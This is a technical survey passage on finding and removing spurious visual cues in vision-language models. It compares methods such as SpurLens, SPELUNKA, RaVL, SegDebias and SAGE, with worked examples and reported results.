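On COCO, the gaps of the four models with a baseline are clearly above chance. On HardImageNet, a set of 15 ImageNet classes with strong spurious cues, Qwen2-VL's gap was 5.9 points, compared with 5.3 for the random orders, so there is little evidence that SpurLens found anything for that model. The hallucination gaps have no baseline, but chance can't explain the largest of them. On random ImageNet photographs without the object, LLaVA-1.6 answered "yes" 2.2% of the time. At about that rate, with 50 images in each set, the largest of 16 gaps would be about 5 points by chance, whereas LLaVA-1.6's gap on ImageNet was 17.4.

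### Checking the detector and the labels

Hosseini and colleagues had people check the ten images a detector scored highest and the ten it scored lowest for one cue in each of 20 COCO and 25 ImageNet classes. These reviewers agreed with the detector about whether the cue was present in 93% of the COCO images and 90% of the ImageNet images. Agreement was lower for the high-scoring images, at 89% for COCO and 84% for ImageNet, so the cue was missing from about one in six of the high-scoring ImageNet images. Such errors put images in the wrong set, which would normally make a real gap between the two sets look smaller.

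In a second check, people labelled the cue for 20 object-cue pairs from COCO, and Hosseini and colleagues recomputed the recognition gaps from these labels. The new gaps had a correlation of 0.988 with those based on the detector, so the detector is good enough for this purpose, at least on COCO. Hosseini and colleagues describe the search as free of human supervision, although a person also reviewed the detector's results for the HardImageNet classes.

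Neither check shows that the cue itself causes the gap. A photograph that shows a wrist rest is probably a close view of a desk, so the keyboard in it will be large. In a photograph of a whole office, the keyboard may be a few pixels high and the wrist rest invisible. A model that ignored wrist rests would still recognise more keyboards in the photographs that show them. The same problem affects trucks, for which GPT-4o-mini's strongest cue was a trailer hitch, with a gap of 52 points. Comparing only images where the object is a similar size would rule out object size as the explanation.

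The labels are a larger concern for hallucination. COCO divides its objects into groups such as food and vehicles, and Hosseini and colleagues searched for hallucinations among images from the same group as the target. For "sandwich", the strongest cue for four of the five models was mustard, with gaps of 31 to 68 points. Hot dogs are a separate category in the food group, so many of the mustard pictures presumably show hot dogs, and calling a hot dog a sandwich is not really a hallucination. For "potted plant", LLaVA-1.6 had a gap of 83 points with a vase as the cue. Hosseini and colleagues excluded three objects that COCO's annotators had often left unlabelled, but the remaining averages probably still include some correct or debatable answers.

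### Removing the object and keeping its surroundings

Hosseini and colleagues ran a further experiment that avoids the problem of object size by removing the object. Using outlines that come with the datasets, they deleted every image patch that contained any part of the target from the open models' input, then asked the models whether the target was in the picture.

On COCO, Qwen2-VL answered "yes" for 35.3% of these images when the surroundings included the strongest cue and 15.1% when they did not. Both rates are much higher than for ordinary photographs without the object. These images all show scenes that originally contained the object, so even those without the strongest cue include other hints. The missing patches also make the images unlike anything in training, which may itself cause errors. Even on completely black images, Qwen2-VL answered "yes" 5.5% of the time.

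To test whether the image encoder is at fault, Hosseini and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the embeddings from Qwen2-VL's encoder, without the language model. Over the 15 HardImageNet classes, the classifiers' average gap in one comparison was 8.2 points, similar to the full model's. But the correlation between the two sets of gaps was only 0.25, which could easily be chance with 15 classes; the rank correlation was 0.48. The encoder responds to surroundings, as earlier evidence from LLaVA would suggest, but its gaps don't reliably predict which objects the full model will miss. Rewording the question did not remove the full models' gaps.

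### Taking the candidates from captions

SpurLens can only test cues that GPT-4 suggests. When Hosseini and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for cues for the COCO objects, only 43% of its suggestions had a near-equivalent on GPT-4's list. SpurLens would therefore test many different cues if it used a different language model.

Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, take the candidates from the images themselves. Their method works on CLIP-type models used for image search, where a user types a query and the model ranks the images by similarity. It needs a set of images of one subject, such as faces or televisions, but no labels:

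1. A captioning model, BLIP, describes every image.
2. A language model, Llama 3.1, extracts the objects and descriptions from each caption, in at most two words each. From the caption of a portrait, it might take "glasses", "suit" and "blurry background". Parent and colleagues call these entities.
3. A clustering program merges entities with the same meaning, such as "tv" and "television", and drops those that appear fewer than ten times.
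4. The tested model ranks all the images for a query, and the method keeps the top k.
5. The shift of an entity is its frequency in the top k minus its frequency in the whole set.

If 20% of all portraits have "smiling" in their captions, but 32% of the top results for "person" do, the shift is 12 points. To separate shifts from sampling noise, Parent and colleagues resample the images 1,000 times and keep an entity only if the middle 95% of the resulting shifts excludes zero. They usually also require a shift of at least 5 points.

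Testing candidate cues doesn't require a task with right and wrong answers. Nobody can measure a model's accuracy on the query "good person", but the images it ranks highest can still differ from the rest. AIMv2, a newer CLIP-type model, ranked smiling faces higher for that query on FairFace, one of the face datasets used to test SLANT. For the query "person", 20 entities had a shift above 5 points in at least one tested model. With AIMv2, "Asian woman" rose by 18.7 points, "Asian man" by 16.9 and "smiling" by 12.3, although every image in the dataset shows a person.

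Testing many entities creates the same problem as taking the largest of many gaps. Out of 200 entities with no real shift, about ten would pass a 95% test by chance, although the 5-point minimum removes some. Parent and colleagues therefore repeated the query on UTKFace, the other face dataset from the SLANT experiments. Of the 15 associations that were significant on FairFace and available in both sets, 14 had the same sign on UTKFace. If each sign had an even chance of matching, 14 or more would match about once in 2,000 tries.

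The 15 associations are entity-model pairs that cover only 12 different entities, and "Asian man" and "Asian woman" each count for two models. The pairs are therefore not independent, and the true odds are less extreme. Some of the matches are also very weak. For example, the shift for "shirt" with one CLIP model was 6.1 points on FairFace but 0.4 on UTKFace. The single mismatch was "smiling" with a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B, which fell by 8.7 points on one dataset and rose by 2.0 on the other. The repetition across datasets is good evidence for the large shifts but little evidence for the small ones.

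### Testing SPELUNKA with a known cue

In one test, Parent and colleagues planted a cue by converting half of the television pictures in Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from around the world, to black and white. They ranked the pictures with CLIP for the query "expensive". SPELUNKA identified "black-and-white" as the entity with the largest shift. None of the top 20 images was black and white, which has about a one-in-a-million probability of happening by chance.

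The Waterbirds test is much weaker. It shows that words such as "water", "ocean", "trees" and "forest" are common in the captions of the test images. This confirms that the captioner mentions backgrounds, but not that the method detected a model's preference for one of them.

Parent and colleagues also tested how well the entities predict a model's ranking. They took the 16 entities with the largest shifts, measured each image's similarity to these words with the same CLIP model, and trained a classifier on the similarities to pick out the top 5% of images for a query. The average AUROC over six queries was 0.93, where 0.5 is chance. For jewellery, it was also 0.93, compared with 0.80 for the best of four methods adapted from earlier work. With only two entities, the jewellery score was 0.56, lower than three of those four methods.

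A high score means that the words describe the top images well, which helps explain the ranking, but it does not show that the cue they name is spurious. For example, "bracelet" could predict which images CLIP ranks highest for "jewelry", but this cue is not spurious because bracelets are jewelry.

### What a biased captioner does to the result

BLIP learned from web images too, so its captions may contain associations of their own. Parent and colleagues argue that this does not change the direction of a shift. Let t be the share of images with an entity in which the captioner mentions it, and f the share of images without the entity in which the captioner mentions it anyway. If the entity is really present in a share p of the images, the captions will show it in

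observed share = t · p + f · (1 − p) = f + (t − f) · p

If t and f are the same in the top results and in the whole set, f cancels when one observed share is subtracted from the other:

observed shift = (t − f) · true shift

As long as the captioner mentions the entity more often when it is there than when it is not, t − f is positive and the observed shift has the right sign. It is also smaller than the true shift. In the first two rows of this invented example, a true shift of 20 points appears as 14:

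| Images | Truly smiling | Smiles mentioned (t) | Smiles invented (f) | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole set | 30% | 80% | 10% | 31% |
| Top results, more smiles | 50% | 80% | 10% | 45% |
| Top results, same share of smiles | 30% | 80% | 30% | 45% |

In the last row, the assumption fails. The top results have the same share of smiling people as the whole set, but the captioner wrongly reports a smile in 30% of the unsmiling faces instead of 10%. The observed share is 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.30 = 45%, so the same 14-point shift appears without any real difference in smiling.

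The captioner's errors can easily look like the tested model's preferences, because the top results are not a random sample. Suppose the model ranks brightly lit studio portraits highest for the query "person", and BLIP tends to write "smiling" for any such portrait because many of its training captions described smiling people in them. The method would then report that the model favors smiles when it only favors the lighting. Repeating the search on UTKFace would not reveal the mistake if BLIP made the same error there. Parent and colleagues found similar results with two other captioners, LLaVA and Qwen3-VL, on the entities they checked. This makes such a mistake less likely, but those models also learned from web data and may share BLIP's errors. A person could check directly by labeling the entity in the top results and in a random sample.

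Small samples are a separate limit. For the case where t and f stay the same, Parent and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the observed shift is within

ε = √( ½ · (1/k + 1/n) · ln(4/δ) )

of its expected value, where n is the number of images in the whole set. With 2,000 images, the top 100 and 95% confidence, ε is about 15 points. The formula would therefore not guarantee even the sign of the 14-point shift in the example. It is a cautious bound, and the resampling test can detect smaller shifts, but most of the shifts reported for faces are below 10 points and depend on that test alone.

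### Grouping parts of images

A cue can also be hard to put into words in advance, or too small for a caption to mention. *RaVL* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) searches for such cues among the parts of images. It targets CLIP-type models fine-tuned on a smaller collection, such as chest X-rays with reports, though it also works on models as released. It needs images with correct class labels to identify the model's errors.

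RaVL first divides every image into regions, such as quarters or boxes proposed by a detector, and uses the model being tested to compute an embedding of each region. It then clusters similar regions from different images, so flowers might form one cluster and butterfly wings another. Finally, it uses two scores to determine which clusters matter.

RaVL computes the first, the influence score, from misclassified images that contain a region from the cluster, using only classes on which the model does worse with the cluster than without it. In each image, RaVL finds the region most similar to the wrong label the model chose. For each class, it then calculates the share of these images in which that region belongs to the cluster. The influence score is the highest share across classes, and RaVL discards clusters that score below 0.25.

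The second score compares accuracy on images with and without the cluster. For each class,

gap = w · (accuracy with − accuracy without), where w = 2 · min(n_with, n_without) / (n_with + n_without)

The weight w is 1 when half the images contain the cluster and approaches 0 when almost all or almost none do, so a difference based on only a few images gets little weight. RaVL sums the absolute values of the gaps over all classes and ranks the clusters by the total.

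In an invented example, the cluster consists of flowers. Among 100 butterfly photos, the model is right on 95% of the 80 with flowers and 60% of the 20 without. The gap is 35 points and its weight is 0.4, so the weighted gap is 14 points. Among 100 beetle photos, the model is right on 50% of the 30 with flowers and 90% of the 70 without, so the weighted gap is 0.6 × 40 = 24 points. The two weighted gaps add up to 38. Leaves would have a similar total if they usually appeared beside the flowers. But if the flowers were the best match for "butterfly" in 12 of the 15 misclassified beetle photos with flowers, their influence score would be 0.8, while the leaves could score at most 0.2 and would drop out.

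To test RaVL, Varma and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP models on data with a planted cue. In some datasets a red rectangle accompanied one digit or item of clothing, and in others two kinds of COCO object appeared together, such as people and couches. They kept 654 cases in which the model had clearly learned the association, meaning the cue changed accuracy by more than 10 points in both directions. In these cases, an average of 61.8% of the ten most typical regions in RaVL's top cluster contained the planted cue. The figure was 91.1% for the strongest associations, where the cue changed accuracy by more than 40 points.

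Varma and colleagues describe this as a 191% improvement over the closest baseline, a random ordering of the regions that scored 21.2%. All four earlier methods did slightly worse than random on the full set of cases, but one reached 42.0% on the strongest associations, so it is a stronger baseline there. For COCO, the method received boxes drawn by human annotators, which made the task easier than it would be in practice. Even so, only 46.0% of the regions contained the cue in the COCO cases with one of the two CLIP models.

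RaVL tested models as released and found that CLIP ViT-B/16 recognised fast food restaurants 48.2 points more often when the picture contained a shop sign with text. Like the Apple logo for the iPod, this cue is partly legitimate, because a sign with a restaurant's name on it is good evidence. A clearer case is PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on medical images, which detected an enlarged heart in chest X-rays 15.3 points more often when metal clips in the patient's clothing were visible.

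RaVL also repairs the model by fine-tuning it with a new loss that separates the cluster's regions from the labels, so this is not an inference-time mitigation. In the COCO cases where the search had worked best, the repaired model's worst-group accuracy was 40.8%, against 37.7% for the next best method.

### Reading associations from the weights

The methods so far rely on observing what a model does with images. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, try to read a model's associations from its internal connections. They work on vision transformers, which process an image in a series of layers and are the type of image encoder used in CLIP's ViT models.

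They train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce part of the computation in each layer. It has a dictionary of 6,144 features, of which only about 35 may be active at a time. This restriction encourages each feature to represent one recognisable thing, such as a wheel or the colour blue. Every feature has a set of weights through which it reads from its own layer and another through which it writes to later layers. The strength of the link from feature s to a later feature t is the inner product

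w(s → t) = ⟨ what s writes to the layers between them, what t reads ⟩

Chen and colleagues multiply the link strength w by the share of cases in which both features are active, because two features can be strongly linked and almost never be active together. They call the resulting network of features a concept circuit.

To test whether these links affect CLIP's accuracy, they took 50 ImageNet classes and replaced the ten features most strongly linked to each class with their average values. Accuracy fell from 60% to 22%. It did not fall when they replaced random features, and it fell only to 48% when they chose the features by the unadjusted weights w.

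The search for spurious cues starts from the feature that most influences a class. It compares how strongly each earlier feature is linked to this one with how often the two are active in images of the class. A strong link counts as spurious if the earlier feature rarely appears with the class, and as causal if it often does. For an encoder trained on ImageNet, the search found graffiti as a cue for "freight car" and a bird feeder as a cue for "hummingbird", both of which earlier research had identified.

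The results for two classes are only a demonstration, and neither comes from a vision-language model, although the check on the 50 classes included CLIP. The rule also treats rarity as the sign of a spurious cue, but the most harmful backgrounds are often common. Water appears in most photographs of waterbirds, so the rule would count a strong link from water to "waterbird" as causal. It would also count a rare but genuine feature, such as unusual plumage, as spurious. Chen and colleagues combined images from three datasets to reduce this problem, but water would be common in waterbird photographs from any of them.

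### What each method needs and what it cannot name

| Method | What it needs | What names the cue | Cues it cannot name |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpurLens | Images labelled for the object, and the model's answers | GPT-4 | Cues GPT-4 does not suggest, and those without an outline, such as lighting |
| SPELUNKA | Unlabelled images of one subject, and the model's similarity scores | The captioner | Anything the captions leave out or mention fewer than ten times |
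| RaVL | Images with class labels, and embeddings of their regions | A person who looks at the cluster | Properties of the whole picture, and cues that cause no errors in the labelled images |
| Concept circuits | The model's weights, a trained transcoder and images of the class | A person who looks at the images that activate the feature | Cues that almost always accompany the class, and those that no single feature represents |

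The choice among the four methods depends largely on how much access the user has to the model. SpurLens needs only the model's answers, so it is the only one that works on a model behind a company's service, such as GPT-4o-mini. The other three need at least the model's scores or embeddings, and concept circuits need its full weights and a second network trained for each model.

The cartons with Chinese watermarks would be hard for all four methods. GPT-4 would probably not list a watermark among the things found near a carton, and a short caption would probably describe only the box. RaVL could find the watermark if the regions were small enough to separate it from the carton and the labelled images included some with the watermark and some without. ImageNet's validation set would not work because it has no watermarked cartons. A concept circuit might contain a feature for Chinese characters,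 but if watermarks were common among the carton images, that feature would be classed as causal.

Combining the methods would narrow some of these gaps. SpurLens could take its candidates from caption entities instead of depending on GPT-4's list. The model's yes-or-no answers would then test an association that had appeared only in a ranking. Both methods would still miss a transparent watermark that the captioner overlooks.

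## Removing the cue from the image by cropping, masking or segmentation

Once a search has identified a cue, a user can try to remove it from the image before the model processes it. This requires no training or changes to the model. SLANT crops or masks logos, and both methods work best when the logo is small and separate from the subject of the image. SegDebias instead locates the subject and neutralises everything around it.

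### Averaging over ten crops

The first fix cuts five overlapping crops from an image, one at each corner and one in the centre. It then mirrors the image and repeats the cuts, which gives ten crops. Qraitem and colleagues adopted this procedure from early image classifiers. The model M scores every label on each crop xₖ, and the label with the highest average score wins:

scores(x) = (1/10) · [M(x₁) + M(x₂) + … + M(x₁₀)]

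For a CLIP-type model, the scores are the scaled similarities before the softmax. A logo in one corner appears whole in only some of the crops, so it should affect only some of the scores being averaged.

The size of that part depends on the size of the crops. For example, a 40 by 40 pixel logo might be in the top left corner of a 256 by 256 pixel image. The table gives the share of this logo that remains in each crop. The mirrored crops have the same shares, so they don't change the average.

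| Position of the crop | 224-pixel crops | 128-pixel crops |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | 100% | 100% |
| Top right | 20% | 0% |
| Bottom left | 20% | 0% |
| Bottom right | 4% | 0% |
| Centre | 36% | 0% |
| Average | 36% | 20% |

In the invented parking meter example, the scaled score for "parking meter" was 2 points above the score for "traffic light" without the logo and 2 points below it with the logo, so the logo shifted the difference by 4 points. If the shift is proportional to the visible share of the logo, large crops give an average difference of 2 − 0.36 × 4 = 0.56, and the model then chooses "parking meter" with a probability of 64%. Small crops give a difference of 1.2 and a probability of 77%.

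A real encoder may not respond in proportion to how much of the logo a crop keeps. A fragment might have no effect, but a small crop also enlarges any logo that remains, because the encoder resizes every crop to the same input size. The logo covers 2.4% of the full image but 9.8% of the 128-pixel crop that contains it.

The method works less well when logos appear in all four corners, because no corner crop is free of them. Each 224-pixel crop contains fragments that add up to 1.44 logos, and the average difference in the example falls to 2 − 1.44 × 4 = −3.76. With 128-pixel crops, four of the five crops contain a complete logo, and the average is −1.2. The model chooses "traffic light" in both cases.

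Even for a single logo, how well cropping works depends on the logo's position. If the same logo is in the middle of the top edge, the 224-pixel crops retain 60% of it on average, which is enough to make "traffic light" the top prediction again. In later tests of web artifacts, Qraitem and colleagues found that the top centre was the most effective position. Printed words there misled the models in up to 70% of cases. The SLANT experiments placed logos only in corners, so they probably overestimate how well cropping would work against someone who can choose the position.

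### Blacking out the logos

The second fix uses OWLv2, the open-vocabulary detector that DASH also uses to check whether objects are absent. The detector looks for logos in the image, a program blacks out any it finds, and the model classifies the result. This takes one pass through the detector and one through the model, whereas cropping takes ten through the model.

Masking can remove a logo completely wherever it is in the image, but only if the detector finds it. If OWLv2 found 80% of pasted logos and its errors were independent, it would find every logo in only 41% (0.8⁴) of images with four. One missed logo may be enough to change the prediction. Many images in SLANT's logo bank are adverts or abstract signs, which a detector may not recognise as logos.

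False detections cause the opposite problem by removing evidence. An emblem may be what makes a meme hateful, and a program that mistakes it for a logo will black it out. Lowering the confidence threshold finds more logos but also covers more content that isn't a logo.

### Results on memes, objects and faces

Qraitem and colleagues found that neither masking nor cropping was best on every task. For detecting hateful memes, masking restored more of both the accuracy and the share of those memes flagged. On ImageNet, cropping was generally better. For choosing between opposite adjectives for a face, the two were about equally good with CLIP, but cropping was better with LLaVA.

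Qraitem and colleagues attribute the difference between memes and ImageNet to how widely the evidence is spread across the image. To recognise a hateful meme, a model may need to combine words and symbols from all over the image, and a crop can separate them. An ImageNet object usually takes up a smaller part of the image, so a crop can remove much of the image and still show the object.

This explanation works best for objects near the centre. In the 256-pixel example, all five 224-pixel crops include the central 192 by 192 pixels, or 56% of the image, so an object there is complete in every crop. A starfish in a corner would disappear from some crops, just as a logo does. The detector, OWLv2, could also account for part of the result. It may have missed more of the logos used for ImageNet, or covered genuine evidence such as the Apple logo on an iPod. Masking the known positions of the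 pasted logos would show how much of the remaining error comes from missed detections.

The meme experiment also showed that cropping made the classifiers flag fewer hateful memes, even on unedited images, which had no logo to remove. One likely reason is that cropping cuts out words and symbols. Another is that averaging over crops may lower all the scores relative to the fixed decision threshold.

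This drawback matters because most memes that a filter receives probably contain no harmful logo. Suppose cropping lowers the detection rate for hateful memes by 10 percentage points when they have no such logo and raises it by 25 points when they do. Cropping would then increase the overall rate only if more than 10 / 35, or about 29%, of hateful memes had one.

For faces, how well cropping and masking work depends on the adjective, which the averages don't show. In one set of results, cropping was much more effective for "selfish", while masking was more effective for "arrogant". Qraitem and colleagues advise users to consider these differences. Users who choose the better fix for each adjective should check it on new logos, because some of the differences may be specific to the logos tested.

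Qraitem and colleagues call both fixes effective but acknowledge that in some cases a significant gap remains between the protected model's performance and its performance without logos. They searched for logos using the unprotected model, so the results measure protection only against logos chosen without regard to the defence. Someone who knew about the defence could run the search on the whole system, including the cropping or masking step, and find logos that work despite it.

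### Neutralising everything outside the target

Neither cropping nor logo masking can deal with a forest or a lake that fills the picture. SegDebias handles such backgrounds by separating the part of the image that is evidence for the label from the rest. It works on CLIP-type models with a vision transformer as their image encoder, and Wu and Cai describe four steps:

1. The user names the target, the part of the image that corresponds most directly to the labels. For waterbirds and landbirds it is the bird, and for hair colour it is the hair.
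2. The detector Grounding DINO searches for "Photo of a bird" and draws a box. A segmentation model, which outlines things pixel by pixel, then produces a mask of the bird within the box. For hair, Wu and Cai used a model trained to divide faces into parts.
3. The method blanks out the target and changes the remaining pixels slightly until the image is equally similar to every label.
4. It pastes the original target back into the altered surroundings, and CLIP classifies the result.

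In the third step, let b be the image with the target blanked out, δ the change to its pixels, f the image encoder and tᵢ the text embedding of label i. The method looks for the δ that minimises

Σ [cos(f(b + δ), tᵢ) − cos(f(b + δ), tⱼ)]², summed over all pairs of labels i < j,

where δ must be zero on the target. (Wu and Cai's own formula adds δ to the embedding, but their description and final step apply it to the pixels.) The search stops when no two similarities differ by more than 0.001. With CLIP's scale of 100, such a difference gives probabilities of at most 52.5% and 47.5% for two labels, so the surroundings alone favour neither label by much.

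The method leaves the background in place and adds a pattern that cancels its effect for one encoder and one list of labels, so a person looking at the altered picture might still see a forest. It needs access to the encoder's weights and a new calculation for every image. The calculation took under 70 milliseconds on average on a data-centre graphics processor, and the detector and segmentation model also have to run.

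A background balanced on its own may not stay neutral when the bird is put back, because the encoder combines information from the whole image.

### Results on Waterbirds and CelebA

The table compares zero-shot CLIP before and after SegDebias, using the figures of Wu and Cai.

| Encoder and dataset | Worst group before (%) | Worst group after (%) | Average before (%) | Average after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
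| ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | 45.3 | 71.6 | 84.4 | 88.2 |
| ViT-L/14, CelebA | 72.8 | 81.6 | 87.6 | 85.1 |
| ViT-B/16, Waterbirds | 25.8 | 36.4 | 79.8 | 74.8 |
| ViT-B/32, Waterbirds | 41.5 | 50.2 | 69.1 | 61.1 |

With the largest encoder, worst-group accuracy rose by 26 points on Waterbirds and 9 on CelebA. The best competing method that also needed no training reached 68.8% on Waterbirds and 76.1% on CelebA. Methods that trained on the task did better, reaching up to 86.9% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA.

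The correction worked less well on the smaller encoders. Average accuracy fell by 5 points for ViT-B/16 and 8 for ViT-B/32, and accuracy on the worst group was still no better than random guessing between two labels. Average accuracy also fell slightly on CelebA, which Wu and Cai attribute to the loss of a shortcut that had helped the model classify images of blond women.

They also tested simpler ways of replacing the background on Waterbirds:

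| What surrounds the bird | Worst group (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original background | 45.3 | 84.4 |
| Blank mask | 56.5 | 88.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 33.9 | 60.2 |
| Randomly chosen noisy background | 64.3 | 86.2 |
| Background balanced by SegDebias | 71.6 | 88.2 |

The choice of filling makes a large difference. Replacing the background with Gaussian noise made the model perform much worse than leaving the original in place, so a filling can hurt performance even if it has no recognisable content. SLANT's black masks may do the same, though they cover much less of the image.

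The blank mask produced the highest average accuracy, but accuracy on the worst group was 32 points lower. If the masks are accurate, this gap can't come from the background, because a waterbird cut out of a forest looks the same as one cut out of a lake. A general bias towards predicting "landbird" would explain it. Landbirds make up nearly four-fifths of the images, so a model that recognised 98% of landbirds and 57% of waterbirds, regardless of background, would have an average of about 89%.

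SegDebias may gain its further 15 points in the worst group partly by balancing the surroundings. A blank background may be slightly more similar to "landbird" than to "waterbird", and balancing would remove that difference.

As further evidence, Wu and Cai measured how well CLIP's attention matches the target. They computed the intersection over union between the target mask and the smallest set of patches that receives half of the attention. This rose from 70.0% to 79.9% on Waterbirds and from 52.9% to 66.8% on CelebA. The increase fits their explanation, but a patch that receives little attention can still change the predicted label when the scores are close.

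### What the user must know beforehand

Cropping requires the least knowledge because the user doesn't have to name the cue. However, it assumes that the cue is small and near an edge, and that the evidence remains in most crops. Masking requires the user to know what kind of thing to look for. For example, a program that masks logos won't mask a misleading bird feeder.

Wu and Cai present SegDebias as a method that needs no knowledge of the bias. The user doesn't have to know that forests mislead the model, but must know which part of the image is relevant to the label. This is easy when every label describes a bird. It is harder with the 1,000 ImageNet classes, because the user would have to tell the detector what to look for before the model has classified the image.

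A long list of labels also makes the balancing step harder. An embedding from ViT-L/14 has 768 numbers, but making it equally similar to 1,000 labels imposes 999 conditions, which generally can't all be met exactly. Wu and Cai tested only tasks with two labels.

For other tasks, no region of the image corresponds to the label. No part of a face shows that the person is greedy, and a harmless sentence and a harmless picture can combine to make a hateful meme. Wu and Cai leave such abstract labels to future work.

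### When the mask is wrong

An error by the detector can reverse the effect of SegDebias. If Grounding DINO draws its box around a floating log instead of the bird, the method preserves the log and neutralises the bird, so the model has to classify the image by the log. Such errors are most likely when the bird is small or well camouflaged, which may also be when the background influences the model most. The detector also learned from images and text, so it could be worse at finding birds in unusual places.

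Agarwal and colleagues provide some evidence that this type of segmentation is reliable. They compared masks from GroundedSAM, which also combines Grounding DINO with a segmentation model, with existing outlines for 12,419 images from 919 ImageNet categories. They conclude that GroundedSAM reliably finds the foreground, even when much of the object is hidden. But their prompt asks for the class name and "foreground objects", so the mask also includes distractors such as a bucket beside the animal. SegDebias would have to exclude the bucket, and this comparison doesn't test whether the segmentation can do that.

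Smaller errors at the edge of the target also matter. If the mask is too large, the method leaves a strip of water around the bird uncorrected. With too small a mask, the method may treat the bird's feet as background and neutralise real evidence, such as the webbing between the toes.

*AutoBackSwap* trains classifiers on images with swapped backgrounds. It uses two masks with different thresholds, one to reduce the background left in the cut-out object and the other to reduce the parts of the object left in the background (*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, 2026). SegDebias uses a single mask and its complement, so it has to assign every uncertain pixel to either the object or the background. With two masks, it could blank out the uncertain strip between them.

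### Cues that overlap the object

Even a perfect mask can't separate a cue from the object when both occupy the same pixels. The Chinese watermark on the carton photographs runs across the middle of the picture, so most of the ten crops would contain part of it, and a black box over it would hide much of the carton. SegDebias would keep both the carton and the watermark, because both are inside the target. Removing the watermark would require reconstructing the cardboard behind it, and a faulty reconstruction could introduce new cues.

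In CelebA, where the suspected cue is gender, SegDebias alters the face but preserves the length and style of the hair, which also indicate gender. A model that associates long hair with "blond" could therefore still make the same mistake after the correction.

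## Changing the text prompts

A user can change the text that the model compares with the image, or the question the model answers, instead of editing the image itself. This takes little compute, because a CLIP-type model encodes each label once and can reuse the result for any number of images. The user also doesn't have to separate the cue from the object, which is impossible when a watermark runs across a carton.

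### How wording moves a label

"A photo of a landbird." and "A sketch of a landbird." have different text embeddings, so an image can be closest to "landbird" with one template and to "waterbird" with the other. The wording can also include the cue itself. An invented example for a photo of a waterbird in a forest shows why this might help:

| Prompt | Match from the bird | Match from the forest | Total |
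|---|---|---|---|
| A photo of a landbird. | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| A photo of a waterbird. | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| A photo of a landbird in a forest. | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| A photo of a waterbird in a forest. | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.28 |

With the short prompts, "landbird" scores higher because its embedding already partly represents a forest. Adding "in a forest" to both prompts raises the "landbird" score a little and the "waterbird" score a lot, so the forest no longer favours either label and the classification depends on the bird. This works only if the encoder gives the added words a different effect on each label. If they added 0.04 to both scores, "landbird" would still lead by 0.02.

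*PerceptionCLIP* (2023) applies this idea without requiring the user to name the background. CLIP first infers the context of the image, then classifies the image given that context. The paper reports less reliance on spurious features and better results across groups. It also reports that the method is sensitive to how the descriptions are worded. Using several descriptions reduces this sensitivity but does not eliminate it.

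### Choosing a template for each image

SAGE, published in November 2025, chooses among 80 general templates, such as "a bright photo of a {label}." and "a sketch of a {label}.", without naming the cue. In Ye and colleagues' definition of bias, the model treats "a photo of a landbird" as if it also mentioned land. They argue that a template with this bias gives a waterbird on land similar scores for "landbird" and "waterbird", while a less biased template widens the gap by lowering the wrong label's score.

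For an image embedding v and a template that turns label i into the text embedding uᵢ, the separation score is

σ = maxᵢ cos(v, uᵢ) − minᵢ cos(v, uᵢ)

SAGE computes this score for all 80 templates, keeps the K templates with the highest scores and averages each label's similarities over them. The label with the highest average wins. Three invented results for the waterbird in the forest show the procedure:

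| Template | "waterbird" | "landbird" | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| a photo of a {label}. | 0.250 | 0.262 | 0.012 |
| a bright photo of a {label}. | 0.271 | 0.248 | 0.023 |
| a sketch of a {label}. | 0.221 | 0.224 | 0.003 |

With K = 1, SAGE uses only the "bright photo" template and predicts "waterbird", although "landbird" scores higher with the other two templates. With K = 2, the averages are 0.2605 for "waterbird" and 0.255 for "landbird", so the prediction is still "waterbird". Ye and colleagues use K = 1 by default, so they do no averaging.

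The tests covered three versions of OpenAI's CLIP (2021), ALIGN (2021) and AltCLIP (2023). The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The fixed prompt on Waterbirds was "an image of landbird" or "an image of waterbird", and the random template came from the 80 that SAGE uses.

| Encoder | Waterbirds, fixed prompt | Waterbirds, random template | Waterbirds, average of all 80 | Waterbirds, SAGE | CelebA, fixed prompt | CelebA, SAGE |
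|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP RN-50 | 41.0 | 45.8 | 48.4 | 41.3 | 75.2 | 77.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 27.5 | 34.2 | 23.5 | 46.0 | 68.9 | 76.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 27.6 | 39.6 | 33.3 | 47.8 | 74.0 | 83.9 |
| ALIGN | 50.0 | 46.6 | 46.1 | 47.0 | 78.2 | 82.3 |
| AltCLIP | 37.2 | 34.1 | 29.6 | 42.6 | 80.2 | 83.3 |
| Average | 36.7 | 40.1 | 36.2 | 44.9 | 75.3 | 80.6 |

Average accuracy over all images also rose, from 84.1% to 88.9% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 83.4% on CelebA. RoboShot and TIE*, which change the embeddings instead of the prompts, reached worst-group accuracies of 41.5% and 38.4% on Waterbirds. SAGE also raised worst-group accuracy from 75.5% to 81.9% on PACS, where the groups are picture styles, and from 23.0% to 33.8% on VLCS, where they are source collections.

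Part of the gain on Waterbirds comes from replacing a poor prompt. For ViT-L/14, a random template raised worst-group accuracy by 12 points, and choosing the template by separation added 8 more. Prompt wording is therefore a likely reason why Wu and Cai measured 45.3% for the same encoder without any correction, only 2.5 points below SAGE's 47.8%. On CelebA, random templates did no better than the fixed prompt on average (74.9%), so the gain there comes from the selection.

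### Does a wide separation mean less bias?

The separation score doesn't depend on which label is right. If the "sketch" template in the example had given 0.200 for "waterbird" and 0.240 for "landbird", its separation of 0.040 would have been the widest, and SAGE would have answered "landbird". SAGE can therefore select a template that exaggerates the influence of the forest.

The theory doesn't exclude this case. To prove that bias leads to the wrong label, Ye and colleagues assume that the probability of the right label is close to zero and that of the wrong label is not, so the two are far apart. Yet they justify the score by arguing that bias brings the two probabilities close together.

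A wide separation may also have little to do with the image. With two labels and all embeddings scaled to length 1,

σ = |v · (u₁ − u₂)| ≤ ‖u₁ − u₂‖

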